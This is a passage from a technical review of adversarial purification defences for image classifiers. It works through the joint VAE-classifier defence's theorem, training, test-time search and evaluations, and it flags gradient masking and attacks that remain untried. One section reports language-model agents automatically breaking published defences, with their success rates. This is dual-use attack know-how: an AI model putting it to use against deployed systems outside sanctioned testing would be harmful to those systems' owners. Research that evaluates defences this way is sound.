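Gradients that are hard to compute may also only slow the attacker down. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence is not more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack. Croce and colleagues suggest that extra computation could still help a defender if it forced the attacker to do even more. This trade looks unfavourable for SOAP, because the defender has to run the search on every image, while an attacker does extra work only on the images they choose to attack.

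### Agents that write the attacks

Each of these re-evaluations took expert work on a single defence, and researchers publish defences faster than others can test them. Language-model agents could do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark on which agents broke a version of MagNet, contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

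In the final version of July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that the best single agent, using Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the simplified ones. Several agents together broke 37% and 87%, respectively. The earlier version reported a cost of $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

That version also showed where the agents failed. Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31 of the 51 implementations on an image, made 22 differentiable, attacked 13 with FGSM and extended the attack to PGD for 11. It never found the right remedy when the gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction. Missing or outdated code was another obstacle. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, and Carlini and colleagues themselves could run the code for only 46 of 211 suitable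 papers.

Three of the agents broke the benchmark's version of SOAP, reducing its accuracy from 86.5% to 6.4%, 9.0% and 30.7%. The clean accuracy of 86.5% is closer to what Shi and colleagues measured for label consistency without purification (86.4%) than with it (84.1%), so the agents may have faced a weaker defence than Croce and colleagues did.

These agents are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised attacks on language models, and their attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Each attempt costs a few dollars, so researchers can afford to run an agent against a new defence before publishing it, and against old defences whose code still works.

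Anyone can verify a successful agent attack by running the defence on the altered images and counting the errors, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, the agents left the benchmark's version of the density-based denoiser at about 85% accuracy, the same as without an attack, although Croce and colleagues had already reduced that defence to 33.7% by averaging its gradients over 200 random runs.

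## Training a classifier and decoder to agree: the argument and the method

SOAP's search cannot correct an attacked image that reconstructs well but still gets the wrong label. In *Adaptive Test-Time Defense with the Manifold Hypothesis*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried to rule out such images by training a classifier and a decoder to agree, so that an attack that changes the label also changes the reconstructed picture. They prove that, under ideal conditions, lowering the reconstruction error then restores the right label, whatever the attacker knows. The proof is sound, but real autoencoders can rarely meet its conditions at the attack budgets they use.

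### What the classifier and decoder have to agree on

The classifier $h$ labels the latent vector $z=\mathrm{Enc}(x)$ instead of the image. The system's answer $h(z)$ and its reconstruction $R(x)=\mathrm{Dec}(z)$ therefore depend on the same latent vector.

To say what agreement means, Yang and colleagues imagine a human-level classifier, $\mathrm{Human}(x)$, which gives any image the label that people would give it. People tolerate small changes, so a clean image $x$ of class $y$ has a tolerance $\tau$ within which they still see $y$:

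$$\mathrm{Human}(x+\eta)=y\quad\text{whenever}\quad\lVert\eta\rVert\le\tau .$$

The tolerance can differ from image to image, and its size depends on the distance used.

The latent classifier is semantically consistent if, for every latent vector $z$,

$$h(z)=\mathrm{Human}(\mathrm{Dec}(z)).$$

A classifier is semantically consistent if, when we decode any latent vector and show the picture to a person, the person and the classifier give the same label. This definition does not involve the input image, so a semantically consistent classifier may label a photograph of a cat "dog", provided that the decoder's output also looks like a dog.

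Agreement between the classifier and decoder makes mistakes measurable. Suppose an attacker alters a 7 slightly and the system classifies it as a 2. If the classifier and decoder agree, the reconstruction is also a 2, so it differs in many pixels from the input, which still looks like a 7. The capsule networks of Frosst and colleagues produced a similar mismatch by giving the decoder only the predicted class's capsule. Here the decoder never receives the predicted label, so training has to produce the agreement.

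Consistency also means the encoder doesn't have to be robust. If the label always follows the reconstruction, an attack that changes the label by misleading the encoder, like those of Willetts and colleagues, can be detected because the reconstruction no longer matches the input. Yang and colleagues argue that making a classifier agree with a decoder is easier than making an encoder robust to changes in thousands of pixels, because the classifier and decoder both take a short latent vector as input.

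### A wrong label implies a large reconstruction error

Let $\kappa=\lVert x-R(x)\rVert$ be the reconstruction error of the clean image, and assume that it is smaller than $\tau$. The attacker submits $x'=x+\delta$, where $\delta$ has a length of at most $(\tau-\kappa)/2$. The lemma of Yang and colleagues states that if the system mislabels $x'$, then

$$\lVert x'-R(x')\rVert>\frac{\tau+\kappa}{2}.$$

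The proof needs only the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

1. The system's answer is not $y$. By consistency, people do not see $y$ in the reconstruction $R(x')$.
2. People see $y$ in every image within $\tau$ of $x$, so $R(x')$ must be more than $\tau$ away from $x$.
3. Going from $x$ to $R(x')$ by way of $x'$ is at least as long as going directly, so $\tau<\lVert x-x'\rVert+\lVert x'-R(x')\rVert$.
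4. The distance from $x$ to $x'$ is at most $(\tau-\kappa)/2$. The distance from $x'$ to $R(x')$ must therefore exceed $\tau-(\tau-\kappa)/2$, which equals $(\tau+\kappa)/2$.

The clean image has an error of $\kappa$, and every successful attack within the allowed radius produces an error at least $(\tau-\kappa)/2$ higher. Yang and colleagues point out that a defender could use this gap to detect attacks, but they use it mainly to repair images.

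### A small reconstruction error restores the right label

The defence adds its own change $\epsilon$, also of length at most $(\tau-\kappa)/2$, to get a purified image $\hat x=x'+\epsilon$. By the theorem, if the reconstruction error of $\hat x$ is at most $\kappa$, the system labels $\hat x$ correctly.

The proof follows the route from the clean image to the attacked one, then to the purified one, and finally to its reconstruction:

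$$\lVert x-R(\hat x)\rVert\le\underbrace{\lVert\delta\rVert}_{\text{attack}}+\underbrace{\lVert\epsilon\rVert}_{\text{purification}}+\underbrace{\lVert\hat x-R(\hat x)\rVert}_{\text{remaining error}}\le\frac{\tau-\kappa}{2}+\frac{\tau-\kappa}{2}+\kappa=\tau .$$

The reconstruction is within people's tolerance of the clean image, so people see $y$ in it, and a consistent classifier answers $y$.

A suitable $\epsilon$ always exists, because $\epsilon=-\delta$ restores the clean image, whose reconstruction error is $\kappa$. Any image within the purification budget will do if its reconstruction error is low enough, even if it looks unnatural, so the defence doesn't need to recover the clean image.

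The protected radius is only half of $\tau-\kappa$ because the tolerance has to cover the attack, the purification and the remaining error, and the purification needs as large a budget as the attack to undo it.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker chose $\delta$, so within the protected radius a white-box attacker can do no more than an oblivious one unless one of the proof's conditions fails. An adaptive attacker should therefore look for latent vectors on which the classifier and decoder disagree, or for images for which the search does not reach a low reconstruction error.

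Suppose that, for MNIST digits under L-infinity distance, people tolerate a change of 85/255, a third of the pixel range, and the clean reconstruction error is 25/255. The protected radius is then $(85-25)/(2 \cdot 255)=30/255$. An attack within that radius can succeed only by pushing the reconstruction error above $(85+25)/(2 \cdot 255)=55/255$. If purification brings the error back down to 25/255, the reconstruction is at most $(30+30+25)/255=85/255$ from the clean image, which is the limit of the tolerance.

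| Tolerance $\tau$ | Clean error $\kappa$ | Protected radius | Error after a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85/255 | 25/255 | 30/255 | above 55/255 |
| 85/255 | 65/255 | 10/255 | above 75/255 |
| 85/255 | 0 | 42.5/255 | above 42.5/255 |
| 125/255 | 25/255 | 50/255 | above 75/255 |

Even with a perfect autoencoder, the theorem covers perturbations only up to half the size that people tolerate. If people tolerate 85/255, it covers 42.5/255, but Yang and colleagues attack MNIST with a budget of 50/255. For the theorem to cover that attack, people would have to tolerate at least 100/255, or 125/255 if the autoencoder's error on clean images is 25/255.

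The first draft, from October 2022, avoided the halving by making a stronger assumption: any two images that each have a clear class share the same class if they lie within $\tau$ of each other. This gives an attacked image the full tolerance, even though the attack has already moved it towards another class. The final version, published in 2024 as *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, measures the tolerance only from the clean image, which is more realistic but shrinks the guaranteed radius. The draft's example tolerance for SVHN, 8/255, would protect a radius of at most 4/255 under the final theorem, half the attack budget that Yang and colleagues use on SVHN.

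### Training the parts together

Nobody can compute $\mathrm{Human}(x)$, so training can't enforce consistency directly. Yang and colleagues instead train a VAE and a classifier on the same latent vectors, maximising

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\log h_y(z),$$

where $h_y(z)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The added term is the usual cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. They derive the formula by asking for the best ELBO that keeps the classification loss below a limit, which turns $\lambda$ into the price of exceeding the limit. In the experiments $\lambda=8$.

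In the smaller networks, the classifier is a single linear layer on top of $z$. During training, the classifier and the decoder receive latent vectors with the encoder's noise added. At test time, they receive the encoder's mean without noise.

This objective encourages the classifier and decoder to agree near the training data. For a latent vector drawn from a training image of class $y$, the classification loss pushes the predicted label towards $y$, and the reconstruction term pushes the decoded image towards the training image, in which people also see $y$. Because the encoder adds noise, both terms apply across a neighbourhood of latent vectors.

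The noise may also discourage the classifier from relying on latent coordinates that the decoder ignores. Suppose the latent vector has two coordinates, the decoder ignores $z_2$, and the classifier computes the score $z_1+10z_2$. An attacker who can move $z_2$ can then change the label without changing the decoded image. Training a plain autoencoder may leave the weight of 10 in place. In a VAE, however, the divergence term is smallest when an unused coordinate is pure noise with a variance of 1. The term $10z_2$ would then add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the score, so the classification loss would push the weight down.

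But the classifier can also pay to keep a private coordinate. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the encoder gives $z_2$ a mean of 2 for one and $-2$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The divergence term charges

$$\tfrac12\,(2^2+0.5^2-1-\log 0.5^2)\approx 2.3$$

for each image. If the linear classifier could not read the class from the other coordinate, having $z_2$ would reduce its loss by up to $\log 2\approx 0.69$, which the weight of 8 turns into 5.5. The objective would gladly accept a coordinate that tells the classifier the class and that the decoder ignores. A decoder usually benefits from knowing the class, so this extreme case may be rare, but nothing in the objective forces the two networks to use the same features.

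If a classifier has already had adversarial training, Yang and colleagues freeze its encoder and train only the decoder. The decoder then has to reconstruct inputs from latent vectors that the encoder learned only for classification.

There is some evidence that joint training produces the intended behaviour. The same group reports in *Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications* that when an attack made the classifier label a Fashion-MNIST image as a bag, the reconstruction tended to look like a bag too.

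### Searching for a higher ELBO

At test time the networks stay fixed, and the defence looks for a small change to the image that raises the ELBO. If $b$ is the purification budget and $\alpha$ the step size, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a random starting change $\epsilon$, with each of its values anywhere between $-b$ and $b$.
2. Compute the gradient of the ELBO with respect to the pixels at $x'+\epsilon$.
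3. Move each value of $\epsilon$ by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip $\epsilon$ to the range from $-b$ to $b$, and then clip it again so that every pixel of $x'+\epsilon$ stays between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Do all of this 16 times in parallel from different random starts, keep the image with the best score, and classify it.

Steps 2 to 4 have the same form as SOAP's search. Using random starts and choosing among 16 results is meant to keep one bad run from determining the final answer.

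On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the purification budget is 50/255 and each run takes 96 steps. On the colour datasets, the budget is 8/255 and each run takes 32 steps. The step size alternates between 1/255 and 2/255 from run to run. Even with the smaller step, a pixel can move 96/255 on MNIST, almost the full width of its permitted range. The number of steps is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on the search.

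Yang and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as ordinary classification. Running 32 steps on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-50, a larger standard classifier, took 17.65 seconds on one graphics processor.

Choosing the image with the best score works only if a better score goes with the right class. If 15 runs restore a 7 and one produces a 2 with a slightly higher ELBO, the system answers 2. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* instead optimises several latent vectors, classifies the image generated from each, and combines the labels. In the example, this would give the answer 7, though it wouldn't help if most runs made the same mistake.

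### Why maximise the ELBO if the theorem is about reconstruction error?

The theorem requires only a low reconstruction error, whereas the ELBO also includes the divergence from the prior. Yang and colleagues include the divergence because they don't expect their classifier to be consistent everywhere. They assume that the classifier and decoder are more likely to agree on latent vectors that have a high probability given the image, and they use the ELBO to steer towards those. The assumption is plausible, since the training data contain little information about unusual latent vectors, but the theorem does not support it.

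The change of objective also makes the proof less directly applicable. The search may return a latent vector that is more typical but gives a larger reconstruction error. The ELBO sums squared errors over all pixels, while the L-infinity version of the theorem depends on the largest error in any single pixel, which can differ greatly between two images with the same total squared error.

The defender also can't check whether a search has met the theorem's condition, because the required error $\kappa$ is that of the clean image, which the defender doesn't have. The defender could substitute the average error on clean images, as in the stopping rule of Kalaria and colleagues, but some clean images reconstruct much better or worse than the average.

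The theorem measures the attack, the purification and the reconstruction error with the same distance, but Yang and colleagues use an L-infinity purification budget even against L2 attacks. The proof also holds for the L0 distance, which counts changed pixels, but it has little practical use there because a real decoder reproduces hardly any pixel value exactly, so $\kappa$ would count almost every pixel. When the group later applied the method to attacks that alter a small patch of a face, they removed the purification budget, so the theorem doesn't cover those tests either.

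### How much change do people tolerate?

On MNIST, a tolerance of 85/255 is already too large for many digits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter the digit people see. Their automated method takes a digit from another class, shifts and rotates it to match the original, then changes the original's pixels towards it as far as the L-infinity limit allows. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the images, and an attempt counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels gave the same new digit.

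| Largest change to a pixel | Label changed, automated | Label changed, edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (76.5/255) | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 (102/255) | 37% | 88% |

A change of 76.5/255 is smaller than 85/255, so at least about a quarter of the digits have a tolerance below the one in the worked example. The true share is probably higher, because an editor can miss a change that would have worked, and images that people found ambiguous did not count.

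The figures for a tolerance of 0.4, or 102/255, are even less favourable to the theorem. If a digit's tolerance is below this, a protected radius of 50/255 requires a clean error of less than 2/255, so the autoencoder would have to reproduce every pixel almost exactly. Judging by the hand-edited images, nearly nine in ten digits have a tolerance this low.

The margins are small on photographs too. At the usual attack budget of 8/255, the theorem requires a tolerance of at least 16/255 plus the clean error. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label after attacks within 8/255, so for some photographs the tolerance is below even the attack budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which changes of 25/255 could reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. If that is the tolerance, the clean error can be at most 9/255 in any pixel.

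A different distance might match human judgement better. An ideal one would place every image closer to other images of its class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since the distance could be used to classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. A defender who had it would therefore not need the purifier.

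### Can a robust network stand in for people?

A defender could try to test semantic consistency by decoding many latent vectors and comparing the classifier's labels with people's. Collecting so many human labels is slow, but *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that an adversarially trained network can substitute for $\mathrm{Human}(x)$.

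They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The classifiers agreed with a person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority of the other participants agreed with it at least 85% of the time.

The figures are near 50% partly because of the design. When a person has to choose between two classifiers' opposite answers, they agree with one classifier and disagree with the other, so the four classifiers together must average about 50%. The design did not guarantee that the four would score alike, but none did clearly better than the others. A stronger test used 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed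 with each other 81.3% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues chose these images to be difficult, and robust networks would do better on ordinary photographs. But checking consistency requires labels for the kind of picture that a generator produces and that classifiers often label differently, so people would still have to label at least a sample of the decoded images.

### Blurred reconstructions

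The final condition on the autoencoder is a small clean error $\kappa$, which is very demanding in L-infinity distance because that distance is the largest error at any pixel. Suppose a decoder reproduces an image perfectly except for a slight blur that averages each pixel with its eight neighbours. At a sharp vertical edge between black and white, a black pixel beside the edge has three white pixels in its 3 by 3 block. Its reconstructed value is 1/3 instead of 0, an error of 85/255. The error at this one pixel is at least as large as the whole tolerance in the worked example, so the protected radius falls to zero.

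Yang and colleagues note that their reconstructions of CIFAR-10 photographs and CelebA faces are blurrier than those of digits. They suggest that the defence works better on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 because house numbers are easier to model and so have smaller reconstruction errors. We would expect this order from the theorem, though many other differences between the datasets could produce it.

The same difficulty arises with L2 distance. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image is off by 10/255, the reconstruction is about 2.2 from the original. The tolerance would have to be at least 3.2 to protect against perturbations within the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

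A large $\kappa$ removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the defence fails. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, and it is based on the worst image within a given distance, which a decoder seldom produces. The defence only needs people to see the right class in the final reconstruction, as they easily do with a slightly blurred 7.

### When the search misses

The theorem guarantees that an image with a low enough error exists, but gradient search may not find it. The reconstruction error of a deep network is not convex, so the search can stop at a local minimum where the error is still above $\kappa$. The 16 random starts reduce this risk, but an attacker can look for images from which all 16 fail.

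Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, deal with a related problem in a purifier that also looks for low reconstruction error near the input. They point out that errors in a learned model can create false minima, which don't correspond to any peak in the density of natural images. Their method adds noise to a candidate image $x$, has a trained network remove it, and averages the squared difference from $x$ over many noise samples. If $E(x)$ is this average, the method searches for

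$$\min_x\ \max_{\lVert v\rVert_2\le\rho}E(x+v),$$

with $x$ restricted to a small neighbourhood of the input. The inner maximum finds the worst error within a distance $\rho$ of the candidate, so a narrow dip in the error no longer looks attractive. The search prefers broad, flat basins, which are less likely to come from small mistakes in the model.

A false minimum with error at most $\kappa$ would be harmless for a perfectly consistent classifier, because the theorem holds for any such image within the budget. With a real classifier, the label and the picture could disagree there. Preferring flat regions might therefore also help the joint VAE and classifier, but Hoang and colleagues test a different model and do not train the classifier to agree with it.

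Yang and colleagues raise another problem with the search. An ideal purifier would subtract exactly the attacker's change, so two slightly different attacks on the same image would get slightly different corrections. The algorithm doesn't ensure this, so the search may correct two almost identical inputs quite differently and move one of them to a region where the classifier is unreliable.

The theorem also applies to clean images, with $\delta=0$, so they can be used to check these conditions. If the classifier were consistent, the tolerance large enough and the search successful, purification would leave every correctly reconstructed clean image with its correct label. In the experiments, purification lowers clean accuracy on every dataset, so at least one of the conditions must fail for some clean images.

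## Training a classifier and decoder to agree: the attacks and the images

The theorem rarely applies at realistic attack budgets, so the evidence for this defence is mostly experimental. Yang and colleagues report 57.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack that accounts for the purifier, without adversarial training. In a smaller network, the variational design kept 47.43% accuracy, while a plain autoencoder kept less than 1%. Pictures of the reconstructions also suggest that the classifier and decoder agree on simple images. But several signs point to gradient masking, and nobody seems to have tested this defence against the attack that broke SOAP, so its true robust accuracy could be much lower.

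### Plain against variational autoencoders

Yang and colleagues built their small network both as the VAE with its latent classifier and as a plain autoencoder trained without latent noise or a divergence term. At test time, the plain autoencoder searches for a lower reconstruction error and the VAE for a higher ELBO.

The attack in the table is BPDA with the identity. The L-infinity budget was 50/255 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, about two thirds of the usual MNIST budget, and 8/255 on the colour datasets. Yang and colleagues ran the attack with ordinary PGD and with AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD, and the table gives the lower of the two accuracies. The arrows show how purification changes accuracy on clean images.

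| Dataset | Clean, plain autoencoder | Clean, VAE | BPDA, plain autoencoder | BPDA, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.26% → 99.21% | 99.33% → 99.17% | 77.41% | 83.08% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.24% → 88.24% | 92.33% → 84.79% | 3.65% | 60.24% |
| SVHN | 94.00% → 93.03% | 95.27% → 86.29% | 7.65% | 64.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.96% → 87.80% | 91.82% → 77.97% | 0.70% | 47.43% |

The difference under attack is very large except on MNIST. It is the most direct evidence so far that variational training can help, because the two networks are otherwise nearly the same. Hlihor and colleagues found no obvious advantage for a VAE, but they classified its output, whereas this defence uses the VAE to guide a search.

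Purification also lowers accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, accuracy fell by one percentage point for the plain autoencoder and nine for the VAE. A plausible reason is that the plain autoencoder reconstructs most images well, attacked or not, so its search has little error to reduce and seldom changes a label. The VAE's search has a stronger effect, which corrects many attacked images but causes some clean ones to be misclassified. In the 2022 draft, Yang and colleagues suspect that these mistakes occur because the search reaches images with an unnaturally high density, where a generative model is unreliable. In the final version, they suspect that similar images receive very different corrections.

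A larger encoder did better on both measures. With a ResNet-50, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.82% to 85.12%, and accuracy under BPDA was 57.15%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was only 16.87%. Classification took about 102 times as long as without the defence, which is not unusual for a defence that runs a search at test time. Croce and colleagues measured slowdowns of 2 to 518 times for nine defences. Adversarial training does not slow classification, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

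### Does the divergence term help the search?

The VAE differs from the plain autoencoder in how it is trained and in what it optimises at test time. Yang and colleagues partly separated the effects of these two differences by also running the VAE with a search that lowers only the reconstruction error. In this table, AutoAttack targets only the classifier.

| Dataset | Attack | VAE, reconstruction error only | VAE, full ELBO |
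|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoAttack, L-infinity | 53.81% | 85.20% |
| MNIST | AutoAttack, L2 | 67.09% | 81.36% |
| MNIST | BPDA | 68.03% | 83.08% |
| Fashion-MNIST | AutoAttack, L-infinity | 66.77% | 71.48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | BPDA | 49.82% | 60.24% |
| SVHN | BPDA | 66.68% | 64.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, L-infinity | 51.63% | 58.78% |

The full ELBO gave higher accuracy than reconstruction error alone in every row except SVHN under BPDA, where it was two points lower. So the divergence term usually helps, as Yang and colleagues expected when they used it to steer the search towards typical latent vectors. But the VAE's advantage over the plain autoencoder comes mainly from its training. On Fashion-MNIST under BPDA, changing the training raised accuracy from 3.65% to 49.82%, and changing the search objective added another ten points.

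MNIST is the exception again. With the same search for a low reconstruction error, the plain autoencoder kept 91.21% accuracy under the L-infinity version of AutoAttack, compared with 53.81% for the VAE. Under the L2 version, the VAE did better, with 67.09% compared with 20.80% for the plain autoencoder. Testing with only one of these distances would have misleadingly made one kind of training look clearly better on digits.

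The comparison also doesn't show which part of variational training matters. The noise makes the classifier and decoder give similar outputs for nearby latent vectors, and the divergence term keeps the latent vectors close together. Yang and colleagues credit the agreement between classifier and decoder, which could depend on either the noise or the divergence term. Testing an autoencoder with latent noise but no divergence term would have helped separate their effects.

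### Attacking the label and the ELBO together

Like Shi and colleagues' joint attack on SOAP, an attack in the draft looks for a mislabelled image that the purifier would leave alone. With $L$ as the classification loss, it maximises

$$L(x+\delta,y)+\lambda_a\,\mathrm{ELBO}(x+\delta),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon .$$

On Fashion-MNIST, raising $\lambda_a$ made the attack less able to fool the classifier and had no visible effect on accuracy after purification.

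Semantic consistency predicts this failure, because a wrong label should come with a large reconstruction error. Yang and colleagues observed that the perturbations in the successful examples were more related to the picture's content than those of other attacks, which fits semantic consistency too.

Joint attacks also fail against weak defences, as SOAP's later collapse showed. Another of the nine purifiers that Croce and colleagues re-evaluated uses a trained detector. A joint attack on its classifier and detector did no better than an ordinary attack, but BPDA then reduced the defence's accuracy below that of its own classifier. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports a similar result for a more recent purifier. Tuning the step size and the balance between the two losses never made the joint attack as strong as a white-box attack with full gradients. Favouring the classification loss made the attack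 much stronger and the reconstructions much worse.

An attacker who only needs a wrong label after purification can succeed even if the reconstructions are poor. As with SOAP, the joint attack is designed to achieve more than necessary, so its failure is weak evidence of the defence's robustness.

### Signs of gradient masking

BPDA does target the prediction made after purification, so 47.43% and 57.15% are the most important figures. Their reliability depends on whether the attack could find the adversarial examples that exist.

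Without purification, the small VAE classifier scores 17.82% on CIFAR-10 under PGD and 0.05% under AutoAttack. Nearly every image has an adversarial example within the budget, but PGD fails to find it for about one image in six. The plain autoencoder's classifier scores 0.0% under both attacks. The pattern is the same on SVHN, where the VAE classifier scores 16.01% under PGD and 0.33% under AutoAttack. The variational training somehow makes the gradients worse, possibly because the classifier learns to keep the classes far apart so that latent noise can't confuse them. At test time, without the noise, its probabilities would then be so close to 1 that the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes.

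This affects the main result because both versions of the BPDA attack use cross-entropy. If PGD can't get an image misclassified when there is no purifier, the same loss is unlikely to succeed through 32 purification steps. The draft also reports accuracy on the BPDA examples without purification, which was still 24.84% on CIFAR-10. Some of the images classified correctly there may be misclassified only after purification, which still counts as a success for the attack. But others were probably never near a class boundary, and they count as successes for the defence. Part of the gap between the VAE and the plain autoencoder may therefore come from the attack. AutoAttack's other version of PGD uses a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, and combining it with BPDA would be a simple check.

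On MNIST, when the VAE's purification step minimised only reconstruction error, AutoAttack on the classifier alone reduced accuracy to 53.81%, while BPDA reduced it only to 68.03% at the same L-infinity budget. This is another warning sign, because an attack that targets both the purifier and the classifier should do at least as much damage as an attack on the classifier alone.

### What the query attack found

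RayS uses only the predicted label, so it needs no gradients. It searches over directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, and measures how far the image must move in a direction before the label changes. It then flips the signs in one block of pixels after another, keeping each flip that shortens this distance. Because RayS never uses the loss, a saturated classifier can't misdirect its search.

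On the ResNet-50 without purification, accuracy was 18.02% under RayS, a black-box attack, and 23.84% under PGD, a white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues list it as a symptom of gradient masking when a black-box attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box one, and this larger network shows that symptom too.

With purification, accuracy was 70.74% even when RayS had no limit on the size of the perturbation. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so this figure can't be a measure of the system's robustness. The defence's randomness is a more likely explanation. RayS finds each distance to the decision boundary by binary search, which relies on an image always getting the same label. The purifier begins from 16 random starts, so an image near a boundary may be labelled a cat in one query and a dog in the next. A single wrong label can make RayS record a crossing that hasn't happened,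 and the defence then classifies the finished image correctly when it is tested again.

Averaging the answers over several queries would help, but it would take a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues allowed RayS 10,000 queries per image. Even without averaging, using that many queries against a purifier 102 times slower than its classifier takes as much computation as about a million ordinary classifications for a single image.

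### Attacks that remain untried

Yang and colleagues compare their BPDA results with 9% for PixelDefend and 3.7% for SOAP. The comparison with SOAP favours the newer defence, because SOAP faced a stronger attack that averaged gradients over SOAP's intermediate images and ran for 1,000 iterations. The draft describes BPDA with the identity, run for 50 iterations on the colour datasets and 100 on the others, and does not mention averaging over the random starts. They observed that their attacks converged with fewer iterations, but an attack can converge to a poor solution.

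Croce and colleagues warn that BPDA with the identity can be weak against a purifier with many iterations, and this defence takes far more steps per search than SOAP. The averaged attack would be easy to adapt to this defence, since each purification step already produces the image the attack would use.

The draft describes the best possible attack as one that uses second derivatives, but sets it aside because it would take too much computation. Second derivatives alone would not be enough, because the purifier's search, like SOAP's, uses only the sign of the gradient. Differentiating exactly through all its steps would therefore give almost the same result as BPDA with the identity. To predict how the purifier will react, the attacker has to use the sign function in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth curve such as $\tanh$ when computing gradients, so that the second derivatives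 enter the calculation. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can be useful in this way even for a network that is already differentiable.

In the draft, purification raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.63% to 63.73%. AutoAttack ran with default settings and targeted the classifier, so the purifier probably received unaltered images for at least 58.63% of the test set, as in the evaluations that Croce and colleagues criticised. A fairer test would transfer the images with the highest loss instead.

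AutoAttack also stops changing an image once it is misclassified. This makes its examples easy to repair, which may be why the small CIFAR-10 network scored slightly higher after purification on AutoAttack's examples (58.78%) than on PGD's (57.21%).

*Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* links to public code, so other researchers could run all these attacks. None seems to have published a re-evaluation since the paper appeared in March 2024.

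### Faces, patches and larger perturbations

Attacks that ignore the purifier show how much it can repair when it is not being targeted itself. Under PGD with a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the small network kept 44.91% accuracy, compared with 35.49% for PuVAE, which draws one reconstruction per class. The purifier's own budget was apparently still 8/255, so it could not have undone the attack pixel by pixel. Evidently, a change half the size of the perturbation is often enough to defeat an attack made for the classifier alone.

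In *Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications*, the same group used a different kind of perturbation. The task was to label CelebA faces as male or female, and the attacker could change the pixels in a 16 by 32 rectangle on the forehead by any amount. The group chose the forehead so that people would still see the same face.

| Images | Without purification | With purification |
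|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.86% | 91.20% |
| Patch, PGD | 13.14% | 75.75% |
| Patch, PGD with momentum | 6.83% | 76.75% |

Purification recovered most of the lost accuracy, although guessing between two classes would already score about 50%. The attacks ran for 2,048 steps against the classifier alone, without taking the purifier into account. The purifier could change any part of the image by any amount, so it might have painted over the patch. An attacker who knew this could have looked for a patch that still had an effect after purification, but the group did not test one.

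### Reconstructions as evidence

Yang and colleagues print rows of clean, attacked and purified images, each above its reconstruction with the predicted label underneath, because accuracy under attack can't show why a defence works.

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, the VAE's reconstructions of attacked images look like the wrong class that the classifier predicts. For example, when the classifier labels an attacked 7 as an 8, the decoder's output looks like an 8, while the input still looks like a 7. Purification returns both the label and the reconstruction to the original class. The plain autoencoder's reconstructions are sharper and keep the original class even when the label is wrong, which explains why lowering the reconstruction error helps it so little.

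This contrast is good evidence that the training produces some agreement, since the plain autoencoder's pictures did not show it. The Fashion-MNIST examples also show how little the encoder resists the attack, which turned an ankle boot into a bag and a sandal into a shirt. In the capsule network of Qin and colleagues, an ankle boot could become only a sandal or a sneaker. Here, a small change to the pixels moves the latent vector to an unrelated class, and the outputs of the decoder and classifier both change to match, as the theory allows.

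The pictures are much weaker evidence of how often purification succeeds. The grid for these three datasets shows one image per class, thirty in all, and purification restores every label. The measured accuracies after a PGD attack were 86.33%, 73.44% and 72.72%. If the images had been a random sample, the chance of thirty successes would have been

$$0.8633^{10}\times0.7344^{10}\times0.7272^{10}\approx\frac{1}{2300}.$$

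The examples in the grid were almost certainly chosen because the defence worked on them. That is acceptable in an illustration, but a reader who judged the defence by the grid would expect it to work nearly every time.

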